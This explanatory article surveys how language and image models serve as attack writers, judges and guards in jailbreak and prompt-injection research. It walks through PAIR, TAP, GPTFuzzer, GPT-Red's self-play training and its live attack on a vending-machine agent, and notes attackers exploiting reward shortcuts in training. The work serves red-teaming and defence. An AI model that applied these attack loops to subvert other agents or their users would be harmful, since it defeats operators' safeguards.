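# Using GPT-4 and Public Text-to-Image Models as Components in Attacks on and Defences of AI Systems

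## What it means to use a general-purpose model as a component

Since 2023, researchers and attackers have used general-purpose AI models as components of systems that attack or protect other AI systems. In an attack, a language model can write messages meant to trick a chatbot, or read the chatbot's replies and mark which tricks worked. An image generator can produce pictures that mislead an assistant with vision. Defenders also use these models. For example, a language model can screen incoming messages or write practice attacks for training a filter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "general-purpose" for models that can perform a variety of tasks, in contrast to narrow models that do a single job such as playing chess.

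### The models

Much of this work starts from GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. It learned from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and OpenAI then tuned it with human ratings so that it follows instructions. It takes in text and images and outputs text. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, it scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. For anyone building a larger system, a more important feature was the "system message", a standing instruction in ordinary prose that let a developer set the model's task and style.

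Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, had reached the public a year earlier. The best known were OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that Stable Diffusion had more than ten million users within two months of release and accounted for about 80% of the AI images on the internet.

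Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a compressed version of a picture, step by step, until only noise remains. A network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and a coded form of the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise it predicts. At each step it makes one prediction with the user's description and one without, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture matches the description more closely. A decoder turns the result into pixels.

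GPT-4, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney are hosted models. The user sends a request through a web page or an API (an interface by which one program calls another) to the provider's servers, which return an answer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose even the model's size or training method. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machine. The provider of a hosted model can log what people do with it, refuse requests and close accounts. It has no such control over a downloaded model, which the user can also retrain and inspect down to its internal calculations. An attacker who chooses an open-weight model no longer gives up much capability. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

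### Four terms

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should block. For example, if a crossword app's chatbot is trained to refuse all requests for solutions, a player who rephrases the request until the chatbot provides one has jailbroken it.

In *prompt injection*, a model obeys an instruction that goes against the intent of those entitled to direct it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise recipes from the web, and one page contains an instruction for any assistant reading it to finish with a limerick about cheese. The assistant obeys and adds a limerick to the summary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to joining untrusted text to a prompt written by a more trusted party. Prompt injection is called "indirect" when the instruction arrives through outside material, such as an email or the web page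 in this example.

An *adversarial example* is an input made or chosen to cause a model to make a mistake, such as a photograph of a cat with faint changes to its pixels that an image classifier labels "toaster". Text inputs to image generators can also be adversarial. Zhang and Hu's survey describes an experiment in which adding five random characters to the end of a prompt greatly changed the image Stable Diffusion produced. NIST restricts the term to modified inputs, but the wider definition is more useful for generated images, because an image generator can produce a misleading picture without modifying an existing one.

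The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test goals, that count as successful, and the choice between the two can change the figure severalfold. Suppose testers try to get ten solutions from the crossword chatbot and make five attempts at each. If ten of the fifty attempts work and they yield eight different solutions, the success rate is 20% per attempt but 80% per goal.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how badly this can mislead. When each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. The number 392 comes from a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but allowed its own method 392 replies per goal in which to find a success and the rival only one. Chouldechova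 and colleagues also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, fifty times each at a setting that makes replies highly varied. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the goals, not far below the 88% that another study, with a different judge, had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. A success rate is close to meaningless without the number of tries. The *International AI Safety Report* includes that number, saying that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts.

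### Components, targets and roles

A *component* is a model that does a job inside a larger attack or defence system. The *target model* is the AI system that the attack tries to make misbehave. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which one model writes a message, the target answers, another model judges the answer, and the first model tries again. In the main experiments, Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the messages and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers. GPT-4 was one of seven targets. One way to tell the two roles apart is by the effect of a failure, since the attack becomes less effective when Mixtral or Llama Guard does its job badly but succeeds when GPT-4 misbehaves.

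Six jobs recur across the field.

| Role | What goes in | What comes out | Attack, defence or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack writer (attacker model) | A goal, often with the target's earlier replies | A new or revised input for the target | Both: owners also attack their own systems to find faults |
| Judge | A request and the target's reply | A verdict or a score | Both |
| Data maker | A description of the examples wanted | Synthetic examples for training or testing | Both |
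| Image maker | A written description | A picture | Both: the same pictures can mislead a system or test it |
| Input cleaner | A suspect text or picture | A version without the suspected manipulation | Both: cleaning can also strip protection from a picture |
| Guard (guard classifier) | A message on its way into or out of a model | A decision to pass or block it | Defence |

Most entries in the last column are "Both" because the roles describe operations, which are the same whatever the purpose of the person running them. *Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults, with its owner's consent or in the public interest, and it requires an attack writer just as a criminal attack does.

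A single system often uses models in several roles. The pipeline in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses language models to generate varied attack prompts, trains an attack writer on them, and uses a language model as a judge to provide the training reward. GPT-4 was used as a component before its public release. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier, given instructions but no special training, to score replies to safety-related prompts, and those scores became a reward signal in GPT-4's own training.

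A model can serve in a role other than the one it was built for. Meta built Llama Guard as a guard to screen conversations, but Chao and his co-authors used it as a judge to count successful attacks. The verdict may be the same in both roles, but a guard's verdict is used to stop a message, while a judge's is added to a tally or sent back to the attack writer.

### Where the definition strains

Some systems give several jobs to one model. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single "attacker LLM" as Translator (it turns safety guidelines into test prompts), Generator (it builds scenarios around them) and Evaluator (it assesses the replies). A fourth role, the Optimizer, detects when attempts have stopped changing. The model under attack is a separate "defender LLM". The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, as both attacker and defender, and also paired models with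 themselves.

It makes more sense to attach a role to each call, meaning one request with its own instructions and reply, than to the model. In GuardVal's attacker, one model fills several roles. The Generator's calls and the Evaluator's calls go to the same model, but they have different inputs and outputs and can fail separately. On 40 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4 as Evaluator matched the human label 87.5% of the time, and Vicuna, a small open-weight model, did so 67.5% of the time. Llama 2 sometimes refused to give feedback as Evaluator, so the researchers had to restart those runs.

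Those refusals make GuardVal's overall score harder to interpret. The score rewards a model for resisting attackers and for breaking other models quickly. On misinformation, the eight models, including GPT-4 itself, needed a total of 38.3 rounds to break GPT-4, and GPT-4 needed 23.3 to break all eight. The difference of 15.0 was the highest in the group. But a model can attack poorly either because it lacks the skill or because its safety training makes it refuse, and the researchers acknowledge that the score does not distinguish between the two. Purpose-built attack software does not refuse, so this problem is specific to using a general assistant as a component.

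The definition is harder to apply when a model attacks itself. Ramesh, Dou and Xu (2024), in *GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation*, used one model as both attacker and target. With a human grading the results, GPT-4 produced harmful content for 98% of 50 test goals, after 6.7 queries on average. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, did so for 92%. The definition works for most of the procedure, because the model writes the attack in some calls and receives it in others. It fails near the end, when the model rates and revises its own answer. GPT-4 is both the tool and the target in that call, so no definition based on roles can separate the two.

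Ramesh and colleagues have some evidence that models are especially good at defeating themselves. Prompts that GPT-4 had refined against itself worked on GPT-4 Turbo for 78% of the goals, compared with 92% for GPT-4 Turbo's own prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's prompts worked on GPT-4 for 76%, compared with 98% for GPT-4's own. With 50 goals, those gaps come to seven and eleven goals. GuardVal's results point the other way. On misinformation, GPT-4 needed 3.3 rounds on average to break itself, while GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor, broke it in one. GuardVal's averages rest on three runs per pairing, so neither result settles much. The 2024 paper by Ramesh and colleagues does show that GPT-4 could write effective attacks against itself despite its safety training.

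An image generator can be the target in one experiment and a component of the attack in another. Most of the attacks in Zhang and Hu's survey target Stable Diffusion, altering the description so that it draws the wrong thing or something its safeguards should stop. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also lists Stable Diffusion as a target, alongside Midjourney and DALL-E, but it covers MM-SafetyBench too, a test in which Stable Diffusion draws the pictures and the target is an assistant that reads images and text together. "Component" therefore describes a model's role in a particular experiment, and statements such as "Stable Diffusion is vulnerable" or "Stable Diffusion is an attack tool" are meaningful only with reference to a specific experiment.

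### Why general models displaced purpose-built tools

Automated attacks existed before GPT-4, but each new one took work. According to Chao and colleagues, earlier ways of automating readable jailbreaks needed hand-made test cases, careful prompt engineering or the retraining of a large model on objectionable text. The main alternative, GCG, searches for strings of characters that break a model. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so it cannot search directly against a hosted target. An attacker can instead search on an open-weight model and try the results elsewhere. In Chao and colleagues' tests, 57% of the strings that broke Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on GPT-4. GCG ran 500 rounds with 512 candidates each in these tests, or about 256,000 queries for every goal.

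A general-purpose model removes most of that labour because it needs no training for the job. Written instructions are enough to make it write attacks or act as a judge. Any model that accepts queries can serve as the attacker or the target. Against Vicuna, the language-model attack took an average of ten queries, 34 seconds and less than three US cents per success. It succeeded on 88% of 100 goals, compared with 56% for GCG. Comparing query counts exaggerates the saving in money, because GCG's queries run on the tester's own hardware and carry no fee. But the language-model attack succeeded on only 4% of goals against Llama 2 and on none against Anthropic's Claude 2.

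The savings are even clearer when GPT-4 is used as a judge. At launch, OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand tokens that GPT-4 read and $0.06 per thousand that it wrote, so judging a thousand 500-token exchanges, with a 50-token verdict on each, cost $18. Few laboratories could hire a person to read a thousand replies, or build and test their own classifier, for $18.

Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4 and are used in the same roles. In *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to write attacks, with no extra training, alongside a model it had trained specifically to attack.

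## Language models that write and revise attacks

A prompted attacker is an off-the-shelf language model instructed to write attacks. The operator supplies a goal and describes the task in ordinary prose. In most versions, a program then shows the model how its earlier attempts went.

Researchers used language models to write attacks before GPT-4. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, to write test questions for a chatbot built on the same model. The chatbot answered each question, and a smaller classifier picked out the offensive answers.

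In the simplest version, the question writer produced half a million questions from a one-line instruction with no examples. Of these, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The question writer received no feedback from the replies, so it could not improve, and the method relied on volume. It also tended to find different faults from human testers. Only 2.3% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those that paid testers had written for an earlier dataset. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of testing complement each other.

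### PAIR and the feedback loop

The attack that Chao and colleagues published in 2023 adds the missing feedback. Its name is PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, and each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model reads its instructions and the goal, and writes a message.
2. The target answers. It sees only that message and nothing of the earlier rounds.
3. A judge marks the exchange as a jailbreak or a failure.
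4. After a failure, the program adds the message, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's conversation. The attacker writes a few sentences on what to change, followed by a new message.

The loop ends at the first success or after a set number of rounds. PAIR runs many of these conversations, called streams, in parallel. The standard setting was 30 streams of up to three rounds, or at most 90 queries to the target per goal.

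PAIR refines its attack for only three rounds in each conversation. Chao and colleagues tried longer conversations against Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and found that attacks were most likely to succeed in the first or second round. Later rounds helped less and less, and past 50 rounds the results got worse because the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength therefore seems to come from starting many new conversations.

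A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers removed the notes on what to change, success against Vicuna fell from 93% to 87%. The same attacker and target had scored 88% in the main experiment, so the six-point drop may just be variation between runs. Removing the sample attacks from the attacker's instructions had a larger effect, lowering success to 76%.

The choice of attacker model also affected the results. Chao and colleagues mainly used Mixtral, then the strongest open-weight model, and compared it with two other attackers on the same 100 goals.

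| Attacker model | Success against Vicuna | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

Of GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Vicuna, GPT-3.5 did worst, although the researchers considered it the largest. They suggest that this was because GPT-3.5 had safety training that the other two lacked, and because open-weight models are easier to hold to the rigid output format the program needs. The experiment did not separate the effects of these two factors.

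### Branching in TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found two inefficiencies in PAIR. All the streams start from the same conversation history, so many of the opening messages use nearly identical strategies. Most of the attacker's messages also drift away from requesting the forbidden content, so replies to them cannot count as successes.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) replaces the separate streams with a branching search. In each round, the attacker writes four variations on every surviving message. An evaluator model discards the variations that have drifted off the goal, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then scores the target's answers from 1 to 10, and the ten best attempts go forward to the next round. The search runs for at most ten rounds. In the experiments, general-purpose models did all of this work. Vicuna wrote the messages,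 and GPT-4 checked that they were on topic and scored the answers.

The table shows PAIR's original results alongside those from Mehrotra and colleagues' test of PAIR and TAP. All the targets date from 2023 or the first half of 2024. Each figure is the share of goals on which the attack succeeded at least once. Chao and colleagues used 100 goals with Llama Guard as the judge, and Mehrotra and colleagues used 50 goals with GPT-4 as the judge. The target that Chao and colleagues call GPT-4 was a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so its result is in the GPT-4 Turbo row.

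| Target | PAIR, run by Chao and colleagues | PAIR, run by Mehrotra and colleagues | TAP, run by Mehrotra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | – | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | – | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 81% | 96% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | – | – |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |
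| Claude 3 Opus | – | 24% | 60% |

The attacks' success depended more on the target model than on the method. Both succeeded against Vicuna almost every time but rarely against Llama 2, whose resistance Chao and colleagues attribute to its extensive safety training.

TAP does outperform PAIR, but by less than the table suggests. It needed fewer queries against GPT-4, averaging 29 to PAIR's 40, but used 116 to PAIR's 55 against Claude 3 Opus, so some of its advantage came from making more attempts. Using GPT-4 as the judge also inflated TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo, which was 40 points by GPT-4's verdicts but 18 points when the researchers labelled the answers by hand.

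Mehrotra and colleagues also removed TAP's two additions, branching and the topic check, one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, success fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the search 40 times to compensate. Without the topic check, success fell only to 72%, but the average number of queries rose from 23 to 55.

### Mutation in GPTFuzzer

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses the general-purpose model for a narrower task. Its method borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. GPTFuzzer starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online, each with a gap where any question can be inserted.

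ChatGPT rewrites attack templates, which are prompts with a gap for a question. It can write a new template in the same style, merge two, add material, shorten the text or rephrase it. It does not plan the attack or read the target's answers. A program puts the question into the gap and sends the result to the target, and a small classifier judges the answer. Templates that work join the pool for further rewriting.

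The best human-written template that Yu and colleagues tested on Llama 2 worked on 20% of 100 questions. After 50,000 queries, the best rewritten template worked on 60%, and at least one of the best five worked on 87%. In a separate test with new questions, at least one of five templates developed on other models worked on more than 90% of the questions on Claude 2 and more than 60% on GPT-4. PAIR had reached 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Claude 2.

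These figures do not show that rewriting templates is a better method than PAIR's loop. GPTFuzzer started from templates that skilled people had written, and it used tens of thousands of queries to develop them. Its judge also counted answers as successes when they gave the forbidden content along with a warning. Rewriting alone adds little. In one comparison, ChatGPT rewrote the best human template five times with no feedback from the target, and the results worked about as well as the human originals. The gain came from testing hundreds of rewritten versions and keeping those that worked.

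### The arithmetic of retries

All these methods are more likely to succeed when repeated. By the retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, a success chance of p = 0.1 per try gives an 88% chance of at least one success in n = 20 tries.

PAIR's results show how much a reported success rate can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Chao and colleagues also tested ten popular jailbreaks written by people, which averaged 3% against the version of GPT-4 on which PAIR reached 48%. The 3% is for a single try, while PAIR had up to 90. Its 48 successes took an average of 23.7 queries each. If PAIR used all 90 on each of the other 52 goals, it sent about 5,800 messages, of which 0.8% worked. The human-written jailbreaks therefore had a higher success rate per message, though the researchers had picked the ten most successful. PAIR's advantage is that it can keep producing new messages without a person.

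The formula assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. Tries that build on each other break this assumption. The correct expression is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where each pᵢ is the chance that try i succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. A good revision raises the next pᵢ. A bad one can lower it, because the attacker reads its own failures before it writes again. Mehrotra and colleagues found that after one off-topic message the next was considerably more likely to be off-topic too. Separate streams are not independent either if they open with nearly the same message, because whatever stops the first will probably stop the others.

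Goals also differ in difficulty, so a run of failures suggests that the goal is hard. Suppose half the goals have a 20% chance of success per try and the other half have none. The average is still 10%, but 20 tries now succeed on 49% of the goals, instead of the 88% expected if every goal had a 10% chance. PAIR's results on GPT-4 are consistent with this pattern. It succeeded on 48% of goals within 90 queries. If every query had had the same chance of success on every goal, the successful attacks would have taken about 41 queries on average. The actual average of 23.7 means that PAIR succeeded on the easier goals early and gained little from the later queries.

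### Refusal and repetition

A general-purpose assistant may refuse to write attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues list willingness as a requirement for both the attacker and the evaluator, and PAIR's poor results with GPT-3.5 are consistent with this problem. Refusal is not universal, since OpenAI's GPT-Red work used GPT-5.5 as a prompted attacker. But outside researchers have tended to keep using old open-weight models. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reran PAIR and TAP in October 2026 with Mixtral, a model from 2023.

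The choice of attacker model can change which method looks better. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna in attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, PAIR's success rate fell from 57% to 37% and TAP's from 76% to 32%. TAP therefore went from 19 points ahead of PAIR to five points behind. *LJ-Bench* (2026) also reports much more harmful answers under PAIR than under TAP from two small open-weight models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

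Attacker models also settle on one style. In an extreme case, Perez and colleagues trained their question writer, rather than only prompting it, with a reward for offensive replies. More than 40% of its questions then succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Prompted attackers have a milder form of this problem. PAIR divides its streams among three sets of instructions, each using a different style of persuasion, and one set was enough to find 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna.

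For someone testing a system, this is a problem of coverage, because a hundred successes may all expose the same weakness. GPTFuzzer's designers tried to deal with it through the rule that decides which template to rewrite next. A standard rule from the theory of repeated gambles gives each template the score

r + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is the template's average success so far, N is the total number of rounds, n is the number of times the rule has already chosen the template, and c is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours neglected ones. Yu and colleagues found that this rule still concentrated on a few lines of descent. They replaced it with a tree search that reduces the reward as a line grows longer, and the best template's success on Llama 2 rose from 55% to 60%. Choosing templates at random gave 37%. Even so, they concede that the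 output often shares expressions and structures with the human originals, and that truly new patterns of attack are hard to find this way.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR on two open-weight models with different instructions and numbers of rounds. Across all the settings, PAIR succeeded on more goals than it did with the best single setting. A PAIR score from one configuration is therefore likely to understate what the method can do.

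### Results on newer targets

An attack message that works on one model often fails on another. Mehrotra and colleagues took 45 messages with which TAP had broken GPT-4 and tried them on other models. 31 worked on GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, five on Claude 3 Opus, and none on Llama 2. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* that methods with fixed starting templates, such as GPTFuzzer, become less effective and require more resources as models change. In their tests on seven models from 2023 and 2024, GPTFuzzer still had an average success rate of 66%, compared with 38% for PAIR, though GPTFuzzer's rate ranged from 86% on GPT-3.5 to 49% on GPT-4.

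PAIR and TAP write new messages for each target, so they should stay effective longer than any template. Three reruns from 2026 test this on newer models. Tan and colleagues allowed ten queries for each of 100 goals and tested only lightweight commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers larger models and counts an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges agree. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes TAP results for Claude Sonnet 4.

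| Target | PAIR | TAP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 67% | Tan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 17% | *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7% | 8.5% | *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.7% (partial run) | 5.0% | *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* |

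Comparing these rates with those of 2023 is a risky way to measure progress in safety, because results for GPT-4o alone vary widely between studies. PAIR succeeded on 78% of goals in Mehrotra and colleagues' test, but on only 2% in *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), which uses PAIR as a baseline for a newer attack. *aiXamine* (2026), which scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance, gives GPT-4o only 5 against PAIR. TAP's success rate on GPT-4o was 94% in one study and 36% in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. Studies can differ in their goals, judges, query budgets and versions of GPT-4o, and together these differences can evidently produce very different results.

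Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they show wide gaps between models of similar age. *aiXamine* gives Claude 4.5 a score of 96 against PAIR, GPT-5 75, Grok 4.1 38 and Gemini 3 20. Gemini 3 scored about 95 on each of the study's two other jailbreak tests, which do not adapt to the target's replies. A model can therefore resist nearly all of a standard set of jailbreaks and still fail against an attacker that revises its messages.

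An attacker with a low success rate per attempt can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. At 4.7% per attempt, the retry formula gives a 62% chance of at least one success against Claude Fable 5 in 20 attempts, and at 7.7% it gives 80% against Claude Opus 4.8. Those figures are probably too high, because the formula overstates the chance of success whenever some goals are harder than others. But TAP's success rate against Claude Haiku 5.5 did rise from 15% with ten queries to 25% with forty. Tan and colleagues' own method, which gives the attacker more detailed feedback on each answer, reached 31% with forty queries and the same Mixtral model writing the messages.

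## Attackers that are trained, or that write their own methods

PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer change only the text of the attack between attempts. The attacker model's parameters stay fixed, and the program around it runs the same loop for every target. Newer systems change either the parameters or the program. A *trained attacker* is a model whose developer has adjusted its parameters by rewarding successful attacks, so it uses what it learned from earlier targets against new ones. A *method-writing agent* is a model that can run code and that edits the attack program itself, for example by changing how the program composes messages or searches for weak points. The agent's parameters normally stay fixed, and it keeps what it has learned in the program and in its notes.

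### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the largest trained attacker any company has described. It specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a smaller effort of this kind that the company was already running on its browser agent seven months earlier. Both rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

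The training uses a threat model, a description of what the attacker can see and change. *GPT-Red* assumes that an AI agent (the "defender") is doing a job for a user, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, may alter either one tool response (what the agent gets back when it uses a tool) or a small set of ordinary files. It may not alter anything with special authority, such as the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of whatever it will replace. Its goals include sending out simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting a directory.

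GPT-Red also gets a limited number of trial queries. It writes a draft attack to a file and calls a tool, which puts the draft in its assigned place, runs the defender and returns the results. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write a script that tests many variants at once. The results often include the probabilities the defender assigned to each token, and sometimes a full transcript of its actions. Few outsiders could see that much of a hosted agent's workings, though OpenAI calls the threat model realistic.

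OpenAI tested this tool with an untrained attacker, an internal model that does not refuse requests. For the same number of queries, successive tries through the tool broke more scenarios than independent tries did, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. In PAIR's experiments, by contrast, most of the benefit came in the first two rounds. The results may differ because OpenAI's attacker was more capable and received fuller feedback.

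In self-play, attacker and defenders train at the same time. Each round runs as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a starting set of files and one defender from a pool.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks that the attack obeys the threat model. An invalid attack earns nothing.
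5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The program scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both.

For injections hidden in outside material, GPT-Red is rewarded when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender has to ignore the injected instruction and finish the user's task, so it cannot win by refusing to act. In other tasks, a user's message conflicts with a developer's rule, such as never revealing a PIN. Code checks whether the defender broke the rule, and one side's gain is often the other's loss. GPT-Red also trains on some jailbreaks, for which a rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful possible one. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it.

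The validity check in step 4 is needed because a model trained for reward will exploit any shortcut to it. An attacker that could rewrite the search tool's format would win easily and learn nothing that a real adversary could use. Programs and language models check each attack's format, length and position. For jailbreaks, they also reject messages that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a translation, as well as conversations that no plausible user would have. Some shortcuts still got through in related training runs. One attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which set off a check meant to catch emoji and symbols, so the defender lost the point even though it had done nothing its developer would object to.

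Using many defenders also makes the attacks more varied. When OpenAI trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Perez and colleagues' trained question writer had done. When the defenders resist different things, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker does better by probing for each one's weakness. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks it had found for each on the other eight. They did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them. Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helped. When only the attacker learned, it became good at breaking the defender it trained against but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

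For the full run, OpenAI started from the parameters of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. The run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model.

### GPT-Red against people, a vending machine and GPT-5.6

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. It replaced the human contestants' attacks with new ones written by models and ran these against GPT-5.1 in its own copy of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-Red*.

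Training does not account for all of that gap. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers caution that this result does not mean GPT-Red is always better than human testers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not try.

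The most concrete test took place in OpenAI's office, where an AI agent from Andon Labs runs a vending machine. The agent tracks stock, sets prices, orders goods and talks to customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live machine by posing as a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result. The test covered only one machine, and an outsider would have had to build the simulation first. But lenient grading cannot explain the outcome, because checking whether a price changed on a live machine requires no judgement.

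GPT-Red also uses a text-to-image model, OpenAI Images 2.0, as a component. In some training tasks it must submit only a picture, which it makes with this model. The picture might reach the defender as part of a screenshot or as a scanned document. If it replaces a real picture, it has to preserve the facts and figures that the user's task depends on. GPT-Red can revise the layout, surrounding content and wording before it submits the picture. In one example it produced a receipt in the style of the coffee shop in the scenario, with a false web address worked into the design. The paper illustrates these attacks but does not give a separate success rate for them, and the researchers say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on text injections.

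OpenAI used GPT-Red mainly to harden its next model, GPT-5.6. It added GPT-Red's attacks to the model's reinforcement learning and then tested the model in several ways.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeed |
| Human attacks from the competition | None succeed, after correction of one grading error |
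| Strong attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | The model resists between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

The last row is the most informative. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these held-out tests, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks. On the hardest test, however, a large minority of attacks still worked.

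The 4% is a share of attempts, whereas the 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the fall between them is smaller than it looks. By the retry formula, a 4% success rate per attempt could mean success in as many as 56% of scenarios after 20 attempts. On the other hand, OpenAI tested the model without the monitoring and filters used in its products, which real attackers would also have to get past. The researchers warn that ambiguous cases and grading errors keep some scores from reaching 100%.

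GPT-5.6 also had an advantage because OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red, whose own training had already finished and had involved only GPT-5.6's predecessors. GPT-Red can still adapt during a test by querying its target, but a version trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often.

It is hard to tell from the production models how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. On one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but the two models differ in many ways besides their training against attacks. Comparing the models in between doesn't solve the problem, because OpenAI had used forerunners of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. OpenAI trained separate copies of one defender against a fixed prompted attacker,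 against a fixed attacker with the query tool, and against an attacker that learned alongside the defender (self-play). The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

### Agents that write attack programs

Few organisations could afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale, but an agent that writes its own attack methods can work with far less. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a paper by three Microsoft researchers, shows this with a system of the same name. The system gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single file to edit, containing a complete program for generating jailbreaks with nine known techniques to start from. A second program, which the agent may not edit, runs the file for five minutes and returns a score, the success rates by technique and target, and the judges' reasons. The agent writes down a hypothesis about why the score moved,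 changes the file and runs it again. If the score does not rise, the change is undone.

The score is

S = 0.60r + 0.10d + 0.10n + 0.10c + 0.10t,

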